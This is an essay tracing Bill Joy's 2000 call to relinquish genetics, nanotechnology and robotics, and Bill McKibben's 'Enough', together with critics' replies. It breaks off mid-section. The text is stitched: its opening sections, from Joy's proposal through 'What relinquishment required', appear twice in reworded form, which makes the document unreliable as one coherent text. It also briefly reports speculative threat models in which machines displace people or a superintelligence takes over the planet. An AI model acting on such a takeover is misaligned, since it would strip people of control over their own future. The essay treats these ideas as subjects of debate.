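# Bill McKibben's "Enough" (2003) and the case for relinquishing AI, nanotechnology and germline engineering

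## 2000: Bill Joy proposes giving up three technologies

In *Enough: Staying Human in an Engineered Age* (2003), the American environmental writer Bill McKibben asked humanity to forgo three future technologies: genetic engineering that children inherit, robots and artificial intelligence that surpass people, and tiny machines that build things atom by atom. He wanted people in the rich West to declare that they already had "Enough intelligence. Enough capability. Enough," a passage from the book quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Please, sir, could I have less?'*

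Another review, The Nation's *Germline Warfare*, traces part of McKibben's analysis to Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in Wired magazine in April 2000, named the same three fields and proposed what he called relinquishment. This is a collective decision not to develop a technology, or not to pursue the knowledge it needs, even though people could. Joy feared catastrophe, but McKibben's main objection would hold even if the technologies worked as promised.

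The idea of giving up technology was old. In Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon* (1872), a country's "anti-machinists" win a civil war, outlaw mechanical progress and destroy three centuries of improvements. Joy's proposal was similar, but it was new in coming from one of the industry's leading engineers.

### The technologies as people imagined them

Germline engineering means changing the genes of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo so that all descendants inherit the change. Laboratories already did this routinely in fruit flies and mice. Gregory Stock welcomed the prospect of direct use in humans, which he thought might be a decade or two away. In *The Last Human*, Stock (2002) expected it to begin an era of "human self-design".

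Germline engineering is easy to confuse with two medical practices that were already under way. In somatic gene therapy, doctors insert genes into some of a patient's body cells, and the patient's children do not inherit them. By Stock's count, more than 500 trials were in progress or under review in early 2001. In embryo screening, a clinic makes several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, tests them and implants the ones it prefers, usually to avoid a disease. Screening affects which genes the next generation gets, but it doesn't alter any genes and can only select from combinations the two parents could have produced anyway. Germline engineering is not limited to those combinations. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, answered "Anything!" when the reviewer for The Nation asked him whether "adding genes" to people might include genes from other species or genes invented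 in a laboratory.

Molecular nanotechnology was much further from practice. K. Eric Drexler had proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that machines on the scale of molecules, which he called assemblers, could build objects by putting atoms in place. One assembler would be useless for making anything of ordinary size, because there are far too many atoms to move. So the scheme leaned on assemblers that could first copy themselves. If each machine makes one copy per cycle, a single machine becomes 2ⁿ machines after n cycles, which is more than a billion after thirty. The same arithmetic that made the idea attractive to manufacturers made it frightening to Joy. (Ordinary nanotechnology, such as the making of very strong carbon fibres, involves no self-copying machines at all.)

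The main forecasters of advanced robots and AI were the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had both recently published books predicting machines more intelligent than people. Joy found their forecasts credible because of expected advances in hardware. In *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy 2000), a talk from October 1999 that he later expanded into the Wired essay, he predicted that computers would be a million times more powerful by 2029 than the personal computers of the time. He also said that people might well create intelligences exceeding their own within a century. AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks is now called superintelligence.

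### Joy's argument

Joy was hard to dismiss as a technophobe. As a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1970s, he improved the operating system Unix and mailed it to other users on tape at $50 a copy, as he told Bochannek (2011) in *Oral History of Bill Joy*. Later versions carried much of the early internet's software. He co-founded Sun in 1982 and worked on the programming language Java. A week before the essay reached newsstands, Fortune ran a cover article by him titled "Digital Wonders". When the journalist John Markoff asked about the contrast, Joy replied that the Fortune piece dealt with the short term and the Wired essay with forces that would be harder to control. Markoff's (2000) report in the New York Times remains a good guide to the essay.

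Joy borrowed most of his forecasts. He took the picture of intelligent machines competing with their makers for resources from Kurzweil and Moravec, and the promise and danger of machines that copy themselves from Drexler. His most notorious source was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", a former mathematician who had killed three people with bombs. Joy had come across a passage of Kaczynski's manifesto in one of Kurzweil's books. In it, Kaczynski argued that people could, without intending to hand over power, let machines make so many decisions that switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy called him "criminally insane" but admitted that he "saw some merit in the reasoning". Within days, The Register complained in *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) that sensationalists had seized on the quotation and ignored Joy's thesis.

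Joy compared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics with nuclear weapons. To build a bomb, a state needs large-scale uranium processing, rare materials and specialised knowledge, all of which other states can monitor or withhold. He expected the newer technologies to lack this safeguard. Their tools would be small and cheap, and he wrote that "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." A small group, or one person, could then do what had previously taken a government.

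The second half of the comparison is self-replication, which was central to Joy's warning. A bomb explodes once, but an escaped pathogen or assembler keeps copying itself, so the harm doesn't depend on the size of the original act, and whoever released it may not have intended any. Joy's examples were a "white plague", an engineered disease that kills selectively, and a submicroscopic replicator released by accident or on purpose. He added that commercial interests were driving most of this work. The military had controlled many earlier dangerous technologies, and he did not expect companies to show the same restraint.

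This argument fits some of the three fields better than others. The fear of small groups is most convincing in biology, where disease organisms already replicate. In nanotechnology, assemblers existed only as designs. The danger Joy described from superintelligent robots comes less from malicious amateurs than from the robots' own advantage over people, so limiting what amateurs know would do little to reduce it.

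### What relinquishment required

Joy thought the arms race showed what happens when scientists build first and reflect later, as the physicists of the 1940s had. The "only realistic alternative" he saw was to refrain from developing the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He cited the United States' decision to abandon its biological weapons as a precedent. Somebody would have to verify compliance, and for that, Markoff reports, Joy wanted scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics similar to the Hippocratic oath.

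The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the American government gave up a weapons programme that it owned. It did not ask biologists to stop learning about microbes, and no company lost a market. Verification is the harder problem, and I think Joy's own premises create it.

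## 2000: Bill Joy proposes giving up three technologies

In *Enough: Staying Human in an Engineered Age* (2003), the American environmental writer Bill McKibben asked humanity to forgo three prospective technologies: genetic engineering whose changes pass to children, robots and artificial intelligence that surpass people, and tiny machines that build things atom by atom. He wanted people in the rich West to declare that they already had enough. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Please, sir, could I have less?'* quotes his wording from the book: "Enough intelligence. Enough capability. Enough."

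Another review, The Nation's *Germline Warfare*, traces part of McKibben's analysis to Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. In his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in the April 2000 issue of the magazine Wired, Joy named the same three fields. He proposed "relinquishment", a collective decision not to develop a technology, or not to pursue the knowledge it needs, even though people could. Joy feared catastrophe, whereas McKibben's main objection would hold even if the technologies worked as promised.

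### The technologies as people imagined them

Germline engineering means changing the genes of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo so that all descendants inherit the change. Laboratories already did this routinely in fruit flies and mice. Gregory Stock, who welcomed the prospect, thought direct use in humans might be a decade or two away. In *The Last Human* (Stock, 2002), he expected it to open an era of "human self-design".

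Germline engineering is easily confused with two medical practices that were already under way. In somatic gene therapy, doctors insert genes into some of a patient's body cells, and the patient's children do not inherit them. By Stock's count, more than 500 gene-therapy trials were in progress or under review in early 2001. In embryo screening, a clinic makes several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, tests them and chooses which to implant, usually to avoid a disease, without altering any genes. Screening affects which genes the next generation gets, but only by choosing among combinations the parents could have produced anyway, a limit that does not apply to germline engineering. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, answered "Anything!" when the reviewer for The Nation asked him whether "adding genes" to people might include genes from other species or genes invented in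 a laboratory.

Molecular nanotechnology was much further from practice. K. Eric Drexler had proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that machines on the scale of molecules, which he called assemblers, could build objects by putting atoms in place. One assembler would be useless for making anything of ordinary size, because there are far too many atoms to move, so the scheme leaned on assemblers that could first copy themselves. If each machine makes one copy per cycle, a single machine becomes 2ⁿ machines after n cycles, which is more than a billion after thirty. The arithmetic that promised very cheap goods also made the idea frightening. (Ordinary nanotechnology, such as the making of very strong carbon fibres, involves no self-copying machines at all.)

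The main forecasters of advanced robots and AI were the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had both recently published books predicting machines more intelligent than people. Joy found their forecasts credible, partly because he expected hardware to keep improving. In his October 1999 talk *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, which he later expanded into the Wired essay, Joy (2000) predicted that by 2029 computers would be a million times more powerful than the personal computers of the time. He thought people might well create intelligences greater than their own within a century. AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks is now called superintelligence.

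### Joy's argument

Joy was hard to dismiss as a technophobe. As a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1970s, he improved the Unix operating system and mailed tapes of the software to other users for $50, he recalled in *Oral History of Bill Joy* (Bochannek, 2011). He co-founded Sun in 1982 and later worked on the programming language Java. A week before the Wired essay reached newsstands, Fortune ran a cover article by him titled "Digital Wonders". Joy told Markoff (2000) of the New York Times that the Fortune article dealt with the short term and the Wired essay with forces that would be harder to control.

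Joy borrowed most of the forecasts. He took the idea of intelligent machines competing with their makers for resources from Kurzweil and Moravec, and the promise and danger of self-copying machines from Drexler. His most notorious source was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", a former mathematician who had killed three people with bombs. Joy had come across a passage of Kaczynski's manifesto in one of Kurzweil's books. Kaczynski argued that people could hand over power to machines without meaning to, by letting them make so many decisions that switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy called the bomber's actions "criminally insane" but admitted that he "saw some merit in the reasoning". According to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), sensationalists seized on the quotation, although it was not Joy's main argument.

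Joy's argument starts from a comparison with nuclear weapons. To build a bomb, a state needs large-scale uranium processing and specialised facilities, which other states can monitor or withhold. Joy called this a "great advantage" of the older weapons, and he expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to remove it. The new tools would be small and portable, and he wrote that "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." A small group, or one person, could then do what had previously required a government.

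Joy's warning centered on self-replication. A bomb goes off only once, but an escaped pathogen or assembler keeps copying itself, so a small release can do enormous harm even if the person responsible intended none. Joy's examples were a "white plague", an engineered disease that kills selectively, and a submicroscopic replicator released by accident or on purpose. He added that businesses were driving most of this work, whereas the military had controlled many of the dangerous technologies of the past.

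The argument does not fit all three fields equally well. The fear of small groups is most convincing in biology, where disease organisms already replicate. Nanotechnology's assemblers existed only as designs. The danger Joy described from superintelligent robots comes less from malicious amateurs than from the robots' own advantage over people, which keeping knowledge from amateurs would do little to reduce.

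### What relinquishment required

Joy thought scientists should have learned a lesson from building the atomic bomb and from the arms race that followed. To him, the "only realistic alternative" was to hold back from the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". As a precedent he cited the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons. Compliance would have to be verified, and for that, Markoff reports, Joy wanted scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics, similar to the Hippocratic oath.

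The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the American government gave up a weapons programme that it controlled. It did not ask biologists to stop learning about microbes, and no industry lost a market. Verification is harder still, because Joy assumes that a dangerous project needs no large plant or rare material, which leaves an inspector little to find. An oath binds people with a conscience, who were not the ones Joy feared most. It might still produce whistleblowers, and it would slow the spread of methods that others could misuse.

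Eric Lander made a narrower proposal in the weeks before the first draft of the human genome was announced in June 2000. Lander, who led the team that had decoded the largest share of the genome, called for "an absolute ban" on human germline gene therapy. According to The Nation, he was not sure that people should never alter the germline, but he wanted society to have to repeal a law first. His ban would cover one use of genetics and leave the research alone, which makes it much easier to write down than a limit on knowledge.

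Joy himself doubted whether anyone could restrain commercial development, and told Markoff so in the week before publication. In a rebuttal that October, Kurzweil called the developments inevitable and asked for ethical guidelines and oversight.

### Brown and Duguid: the missing institutions

The most substantial early reply came from John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they accused Joy of "tunnel vision". They wrote that he could see the technological juggernaut clearly but could not see any controls, because he was looking only at the technology. Courts, regulators, protesters, markets and professional bodies all shape what becomes of an invention.

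Their favourite example was nuclear power. In *Don't Count Society Out*, a longer version of the reply, Brown and Duguid (2001) recalled a physicist who in 1940 promised cars powered by a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but the country ended up with around 100. Forecasters had counted "1, 2, 3, . . . one million", taking the steps in between for granted. Genetically modified food was a more recent example. It had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, until boycotts, lawsuits and European regulators hindered it.

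These examples show that society can slow a technology down, but they do not fully answer Joy's concern. Neighbours can fight a reactor and shoppers can refuse a crop because these are things that somebody has to build in the open and sell. Joy was worried about people who need no site or customers, and the history of nuclear power does not show whether such people will get hold of anything comparable.

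Brown and Duguid had a stronger argument about replication. They argued that any organism or device depends on its environment to copy itself, and that people can often change that environment. They cited Ralph Merkle, who had worked with Drexler on simulated nanomachines, for the view that artificial replicators function only in carefully controlled surroundings. Building one that survives in the wild is much harder. This is a good answer to the fear of runaway assemblers, but it works less well for disease, since evolution has already made germs hardy and the environment they need is the human body. Brown and Duguid replied that a virus which is too efficient kills the host it needs to reproduce, and that people, unlike the seaweeds in their example of an invasive species, can organise against a threat. These are reasons to doubt that an engineered plague would end humanity, but they don't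 rule out a very large number of deaths. Brown and Duguid said plainly that they were denying only the destruction of society as a whole.

Of their arguments, the one about robots has held up least well. They held that robots could not learn "in any significant way", that common sense would therefore stay out of reach for a long time, and that real conversation was well beyond machines. They also cited a poll at a robotics conference in 2000, where experts rated the likelihood that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale of zero to five. Machines that learn from data and converse in ordinary language are now common. This removes the reason they gave for not worrying about displacement, though it does not prove Joy right.

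Brown and Duguid described Joy's remedy as principled individuals refusing to do certain work, and thought it weak compared with the danger. That is a little unfair, since his essay also called for verification, though it did not say who would do the verifying. Brown and Duguid wanted "radically new institutions" but did not design any. A body able to enforce relinquishment would presumably be one. Their main disagreement with Joy was about time. He thought the last chance to assert control was approaching fast, while they thought the steps to disaster were large enough for society to notice and respond. They also warned that exaggerating a threat can itself do harm, since a frightened society may treat civil liberties as a luxury.

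### Joy after the essay

Soon after the essay, Joy published a short list of suggestions in the Washington Post and signed a book contract. In December 2003, three months after leaving Sun, he told Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that he stood by everything he had written and that very few of the criticisms were "well-considered". By then he had written two manuscripts and published neither. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made unnecessary. In the second he tried to set out what to do, but he was "not satisfied with the prescriptions". He still wanted an oath for scientists, and he was asking scientific communities to police themselves rather than asking the government to do it.

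Joy's next proposals were narrower. In October 2005 he and Kurzweil, his opponent on relinquishment, attacked the American government for publishing the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed about 50 million people. In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called the decision "extremely foolish". They suggested publishing particular findings but sharing the full sequence only with scientists who gave suitable security assurances, and they asked for international agreements among scientific organisations. They also called for more technology, in the form of a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses.

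Joy became a partner in the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins in January 2005. In his February 2006 talk *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, he announced a $200 million fund for biodefence and pandemics. The firm had set aside another $100 million for investments in new materials, and he spoke with delight about carbon nanotubes. His enthusiasm did not strictly contradict his earlier proposal, since nanotubes do not copy themselves, but it was far from a general retreat from nanotechnology. Axios' *The legacy of Kleiner Perkins' 2006 pandemic fund* (2020) found several of the fund's companies working on COVID-19, among them the vaccine maker Novavax, though Kleiner Perkins never raised a second fund of the kind.

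In the same talk, Joy asked whether such investments solved the problem he had raised in Wired. He said they did not, because more technology cannot solve a problem of managing technology. He proposed that companies doing dangerous work should have to insure against catastrophe, which would make the riskiest projects too expensive, and that society should restrict access to some information. He told Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, that such restrictions could cut the risk greatly with little loss of innovation, and that he did not expect humans to become extinct this century. On both occasions, the danger he described was an engineered pandemic, and he did not mention superintelligent machines.

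## 2003: McKibben's argument from meaning, and how reviewers answered it

McKibben kept Joy's list of three technologies. Joy endorsed the book in a blurb on Macmillan's page for *Enough*, writing that genomics, nanotechnology and robotics "clearly threaten our civilization and even our species". This was more Joy's fear than McKibben's. McKibben did write about runaway nanomachines and threats to democracy, but he told the science writer Ralph Brave, in Salon's *Human beings, as currently constituted, are good enough* (2003), that the saddest effects of human genetic engineering had less to do with such dangers than with "basic questions of identity and meaning".

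Better defences or reliable inspections could in principle satisfy Joy, but they would not resolve those questions. Brave also reviewed the book for The Nation and called the prospect a "soft dehumanization", in which people accept the technologies for benefits that turn out to be real.

### The argument

McKibben starts with history. Over several centuries, he thinks, people gained freedom and lost "context", meaning the settings that used to tell them who they were. Cars pulled them out of their local communities, television cut them off from their neighbours, and mass divorce made every family less certain. Stephen Talbott, the editor of a newsletter on technology and responsibility, quotes these passages at length. According to Talbott (2003), in *Me and My Double Helixes*, McKibben saw no point in asking whether the changes were good or bad, since they "came upon us like the weather".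 Genetic engineering is different because people can still refuse it. In steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Modern life has removed most of the older sources of meaning, such as church, village, family and nature, and has left people with their individual selves.
2. Individuals find meaning in their own choices and in effort against their own limits.
3. A person whose parents designed her cannot know which of her achievements, moods or beliefs are her own.
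4. Germline engineering would therefore take away the last source of meaning, even if it were safe and did what the parents paid for.

McKibben's idea about effort comes from his running. In *Too Clever Too Fast Too Happy*, McKibben (2003) describes a marathon he ran in Ottawa at 41, after training for months to finish in three hours and twenty minutes. By about mile 23 he realised that training alone would not get him to the finish, and the race became mostly a test of will. In a passage that Talbott quotes, he writes that if his parents had altered his body to make him faster, they would have robbed running of "precisely the meaning I draw from it".

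McKibben's best-known example is a sixteen-year-old girl who is happy without knowing why. In *Enough*, he asks whether she is falling in love for the first time, or whether an artificial chromosome is making her body produce more serotonin. She will wonder too, and if her parents also paid for extra intelligence, she can't be sure "if even the questions are hers".

Gregory Stock, an advocate of human self-design, had suggested that a devout parent might want a child "even more religious and resistant to temptation". In *Design-a-kid*, McKibben (2003) asks what such a child would be obeying, apart from the proteins in his brain. In *Enough*, he writes that a minister's son engineered to be pious would either suspect that his faith was brainwashing or, if the genes worked well enough, never question it. In the second case, McKibben calls the faith meaningless and the son a robot.

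These examples do not all support the same claim. The girl is unsure where her mood comes from, but she reflects and doubts like anyone else her age. Her trouble requires only that genes have some influence on mood, which is easy to believe. The son who cannot doubt is a robot only if genes can determine what a person believes, which is much harder to believe. McKibben moves freely between the two examples, and his critics' strongest objections were to the robot.

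McKibben knew that parents have always tried to shape their children. He argued that genetic engineering is different because children can rebel against an upbringing but not against the proteins their cells produce. He granted that the antidepressant Prozac is a blessing, partly because a patient can stop taking it. In *Random Genes vs. Designer Kids*, an exchange of letters with Bailey, he cited the biologist Leroy Hood, who had told a conference that engineers would not be able to make every change to complicated traits reversible.

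### Competition, machines and immortality

McKibben also expected parents to lose their freedom. Once some bought improvements for their children, the others would have to follow or feel neglectful. George Gessert, reviewing the book for the art journal Leonardo, quotes McKibben's warning that "there won't be moral decisions, only strategic ones". The improvements would also become outdated. If a couple had a second child five years after the first, better upgrades would be on sale, and the older child would resemble "a nearly useless copy of Windows 95", a phrase Gunning quotes in *Future Fear*.

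The class system in the book comes from Lee Silver, a Princeton biologist who had speculated that by 2350 a genetically enhanced tenth of the population, the "GenRich", might control the economy, the media and the arts. McKibben thought political equality could not survive this. Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason, disagreed. In *Enough Already*, he argued that people are already unequal in strength and intelligence, and that equality before the law depends on their ability to tell right from wrong. He also expected the technology to become cheap, so that ordinary parents could buy what some children now get by luck. Low prices would address much of the worry about class, but they would worsen the race between parents because more of them could afford to enter it.

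McKibben argued that robots and nanotechnology would leave enhanced people with nothing to do. While geneticists worked to make people cleverer, roboticists would be building machines to surpass them, and nanotechnologists would be making it possible to satisfy every want at the push of a button. "What, in other words, are we being enhanced for?" he asked in a passage that Gunning quotes. Immortality troubled him even more. He admitted that objecting to it was "a little like arguing against ice cream", but he thought that in an endless life no moment would matter more than any other.

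On death, Bailey replied that longer lives would come before endless ones, so people could see how they liked them, and anyone who found life empty could end it. He also denied that enhancement would remove challenges. Ropes do not spoil rock climbing, and a climber with a stronger body would find a harder cliff. This argument works well for sport, where people set the difficulty themselves, but less well for jobs and research, where part of the satisfaction is that somebody needs the result. A machine that does everything better would remove that need.

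### What he would keep

McKibben was not asking people to give up medicine. Finn Bowring's review, The Independent's *Enough*, lists what he accepted, with some caution: somatic gene therapy, embryo screening, cloning embryos for medical use, and limited nanotechnology. He refused inheritable changes, the birth of human clones, the conquest of death, and nanomachines that copy themselves. (The novelist Margaret Atwood blurs two of the permitted items in The New York Review of Books. She calls the selection of healthy embryos "somatic gene therapy".)

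McKibben would not allow germline engineering even to prevent disease. His childhood friend Kathy had died of cystic fibrosis, and he feared that a society willing to repair her lungs would soon be "souping up her brains or regulating her temper". He saw no obvious line between repair and improvement. *Faster! Stronger! Less human!*, a review in Salon, replied that societies can draw lines where nature has none, as abortion law does between the third month of pregnancy and the eighth.

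McKibben himself relied on such a line for embryo screening, since a clinic that screens embryos for cystic fibrosis could also screen them for height or temperament. Chessa's review *Enough* (2004), in the Journal of Medical Ethics, notes that he admitted this boundary was murky but trusted society to manage it. It is hard to see why the same society could not manage germline repair. His better reason for banning germline repair was that few people need it. Parents who carry a grave genetic disease can usually avoid passing it on by screening, as he told Brave in the Salon interview, so a ban would do them little harm.

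### Does it matter who chose the genes?

Bailey's main objection was that everybody is already "pre-programmed", to the extent that genes program anyone. No one consents to being born or to their genes, and a naturally cheerful girl did not choose her serotonin either. Bailey argued that if her freedom depends on not knowing where her cheerfulness comes from, cheap genetic tests will destroy that freedom even without engineering.

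Bailey also denied that genes are as powerful as McKibben claimed. Identical twins share all their genes and the same womb, yet by Bailey's figures their intelligence, personality and even weight correlate only 60 to 70 per cent. A child whose parents bought her genes for perfect pitch could still ignore the piano. This is strong evidence against McKibben's image of the engineered child as a robot, but it is a weaker answer to his example of the sixteen-year-old, since a correlation of that size leaves plenty of genetic influence for her to wonder about.

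Talbott attacked the same weakness, although he was on McKibben's side and thought the genetic engineers were promising disaster. He complained that McKibben had helped the engineers by accepting their picture of people as products of DNA. He argued that anything someone can program is already an automaton, so it makes no difference whether chance or a technician programs it. He also argued that when the girl asks whether a mood is really hers, she has already stepped back from it, and her question is a sign that she has a self.

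Chessa recognised an old philosophical problem here. If causes outside people's control explain their actions, it is unclear how they can deserve praise or blame. A gifted pianist could already worry that her unengineered genes deserve the applause, yet people who know about heredity do not seem to suffer much from this worry. In Chessa's phrase, McKibben had put "a new face on an old monster", without showing what harm deliberate design adds to ordinary genetic influence.

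The best attempt to explain how designed genes differ from unchosen ones came from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, the main essay of his book *The Future of Human Nature* (Habermas, 2003). He starts from the way children deal with their parents' hopes. A daughter whose parents push her towards music can argue, refuse, or decide years later that they were right. If they engineer her genes to fulfil that hope, she faces what Habermas calls a "one-sided and unchallengeable expectation", because they acted on her as if she were an object, before she existed to answer them. A person with unchosen genes faces no such expectation, since nobody selected those genes.

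Habermas said explicitly that this does not depend on genetic determinism. Even if the genes do very little, the young woman may see herself differently once she learns about the design, because she had experienced her body as something that grew and now has to think of it as something another person made. He thought people's sense that they author their own lives might depend on a beginning that no one else controlled. McKibben needed an argument close to this one. He came near it when he told Bailey that the technology was "about power", but he tied the thought to proteins that nobody can resist, and the twin studies count against that claim.

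Habermas was less certain than McKibben. He wondered whether people might get used to genetic design and say "so what?", and he accepted that a child who made her parents' ambition her own might not feel alienated. He also allowed genetic intervention to prevent serious disease, because a doctor can presume that the future patient would agree to it. His argument therefore supports a ban on designing talents and temperaments, but not McKibben's ban on germline repair.

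Bailey relied on presumed consent too. He proposed allowing any trait that a reasonable person would agree to have, including twenty extra IQ points and protection against severe depression. He disagrees with Habermas about how far one can guess another person's wishes when it comes to particular traits. Either view would allow resistance to cancer and make engineered piety difficult to defend. McKibben rightly pointed out that Bailey assumed parents would choose only traits that widen a child's options.

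Bowring suggested a simpler danger. Parents who had paid for the genes of an Olympic athlete would be unlikely to let the child spend her time on music or books, so they would control her upbringing more tightly to protect their purchase. The Independent published this as a criticism of McKibben, but it still supports much of his conclusion, because it requires only that parents believe in genetic determinism, even if it is false.

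### Bostrom and Sandel

The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied on behalf of transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed human biological limits, including ageing. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) counts McKibben among the "bioconservatives", who want broad bans on changing human nature. Bostrom separates two fears about posthumans, beings so enhanced that they would no longer count as human in today's sense. One is that becoming posthuman would itself be degrading, and the other is that posthumans would threaten ordinary people.

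Bostrom answers the fear of degradation by distinguishing two meanings of dignity. One is moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, and the other is excellence, which people already have in very different degrees. He sees no reason why a posthuman could not have both. The stunted citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom bioconservatives often cite as a warning, are no counterexample, because their rulers deliberately made most of them less capable than ordinary people. On the threat to others, he notes that societies already use law to protect weaker citizens from stronger ones. He makes an exception for a being powerful enough to take over the planet, such as a superintelligent machine. Its makers would have to show that launching it was safer than not launching it.

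In *Design-a-kid*, McKibben wrote that people are special because they can decide not to do what they are able to do. He based human dignity on this ability rather than on intelligence or health. The beavers behind his house rush to repair any leak in their dam, whereas people have dynamited a working dam in Maine to let fish through. He thought consciousness consisted in being pulled in different directions, and that a runner designed only to run would never question herself at mile 23. Bostrom's examples of enhancement, such as longer life or a better mind, would not remove this inner conflict. Engineering people to be single-minded might, but McKibben would have to show that parents would want it and that genetic changes could produce it.

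Bostrom also answered Habermas, arguing that a woman who believed she had no control over her life because her parents chose her genes would be mistaken, since she would have as much choice as if chance had selected them, and perhaps more. This is a good reply to McKibben's example of the sixteen-year-old, whose trouble is largely a correctable belief. But it misses part of Habermas's point. Habermas had already granted that her range of choices might be the same, and he objected to how her parents had treated her.

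The political philosopher Michael Sandel also opposed designer children, but he rejected the argument from the child's freedom. He pointed out that no child chooses her own genes, and that the argument cannot explain why people feel uneasy about adults who enhance themselves. In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) objects instead to the parents' "drive to mastery", which spoils their ability to accept a child as a gift. Bailey's objections do not apply to this version. However, it is a weaker basis for a law, because the objection is to the parents' attitude, whether or not the child is worse off.

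### The wider reception

Reviewers outside philosophy liked the book. Atwood called it passionate, sometimes hilarious and essential in The New York Review of Books. She agreed with McKibben about what people should do but doubted that they would do it, because they were being offered what people had always dreamed of. She also argued that those who want to perfect humanity consider human beings imperfect, themselves included, and so are in no position to decide what perfection is. The economist Richard Norgaard hoped the book would be the *Silent Spring* of its time, after Rachel Carson's 1962 attack on pesticides. In *Posthuman Enough?* (2004), he also wished for an alternative picture of the future, which McKibben admitted he did not have.

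Brave agreed with the book's main argument but objected to some of its details. In The Nation he pointed out that there is no such thing as "a single base pair of genes" (a base pair is one chemical rung of DNA, and a gene contains many), and he found the medical nanomachines hard to believe. His more serious, political complaint was that McKibben wanted to change hearts and minds but named no economic structure that needed reform, even though companies were patenting forms of life and drawing university research towards commerce. This is a large gap in an argument for collective refusal, because somebody has to overcome the interests that profit from going ahead.

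Support also came from religious conservatives, whom McKibben had not been courting. He told Brave that he wanted to persuade progressives and named Greenpeace among his allies. Russell Moore, an evangelical theologian who later edited Christianity Today, expected to disagree with McKibben but often found himself saying "Amen". His review, *Enough Is Not Enough*, especially praised the book's passages on worship and on the loneliness of modern life. But Moore objected that loneliness and the fear of death are hardly unique to the present age, and that people need a hope of redemption, which McKibben did not offer.

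That objection weakens the history with which McKibben's argument begins, and Gessert raised another. He thought the "true self" that McKibben wanted to protect was an invention of one culture, and that Buddhist civilisations had flourished without it and without a widespread loss of meaning. If he was right, the individual self is not the last source of meaning, and an engineered child who could not be sure which feelings were her own might still find her life worth living.

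## 2003 to 2026: Can a society refuse a technology?

A reader could accept everything McKibben wrote about meaning and still think his proposal pointless, because somebody would build the technologies anyway. *Design-a-kid* mentions the practical reasons for expecting this: the equipment is cheap, surveillance is difficult and there is a lot of money to make. But McKibben thought the advocates' real reason was a belief about human nature. They believed that people have always pushed forward, from Columbus to Neil Armstrong, and so would push past the human body too. His example was Max More, a transhumanist who had changed his surname from O'Connor as a reminder to keep improving.

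McKibben replied that people can also hold back, and he based human dignity on that ability. The conservationist David Brower saved the Grand Canyon from a dam, and protesters stalled Hydro-Québec's plans for even larger dams. McKibben traced this restraint to religion, particularly the Sabbath, when people stop working because what they have is enough. According to Gessert, he regarded flat claims that a technology was inevitable as ruses to prevent discussion.

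This answers the claim that people cannot stop themselves, but the practical reasons for doubt remain. One government can stop a dam by dropping the plan, but a germline ban has to hold wherever there is a fertility clinic. McKibben therefore needed examples of whole societies that had refused something useful.

### Ships, guns and telephones

McKibben's grandest example was Ming China. Between 1405 and 1430, the admiral Zheng He made at least seven voyages, reaching Arabia and Somalia with 300 huge ships and nearly 30,000 people. The emperors later burned the fleet and made it a capital offence to build a boat with more than two masts. In a passage Bailey quotes in Reason, McKibben wrote that "a great people turned its back on a promising technology". He also praised Tokugawa Japan for outlawing firearms for two centuries, and explained that the samurai thought guns crude because any peasant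 could use one.

Bailey replied that this was exactly why the samurai wanted to keep guns from peasants. In both countries, rulers gave up a technology to protect their own power, on behalf of subjects who had no say. McKibben had partly conceded the point. The Christian Science Monitor notes that he admitted only authoritarian governments had had even modest success in denying progress. Brave, who was on McKibben's side, wrote in The Nation that sympathetic readers would cringe in advance at the sarcasm these examples would attract.

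The Japanese ban was also less complete than McKibben thought. The historian David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), describes villages full of guns, which farmers used to keep animals off their crops. Neither refusal bound anyone abroad, and a country can give up a weapon on its own only while its rivals are weak or distant. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan had no navy that could turn them away.

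The Amish are a more attractive example. They examine each new technology by social and spiritual criteria, and many of them keep telephones out of their homes. But Bailey thought they proved the opposite of what McKibben wanted. Amish people can leave their community, their neighbours can buy whatever they like, and neither group has to impose its choices on the other. By the same reasoning, McKibben could decline to engineer his own children and leave other parents alone.

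The New York Review of Books adds the atomic bomb to his list, as something people invented but need not use. No country has exploded one in war since 1945, but nine countries still keep nuclear weapons, so they have limited their use of the technology without relinquishing it. Biological weapons, which were Joy's precedent, come closer to relinquishment, because a 1972 treaty forbids countries even to possess them. However, the treaty set up no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme after signing it.

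### When opting out fails

Bailey's solution works when one family's choice has little effect on other families. McKibben denied that this would be true of engineering children. He called the methods for doing it "the most anti-choice technologies anyone's ever thought of" because he expected them to take away parents' liberty first.

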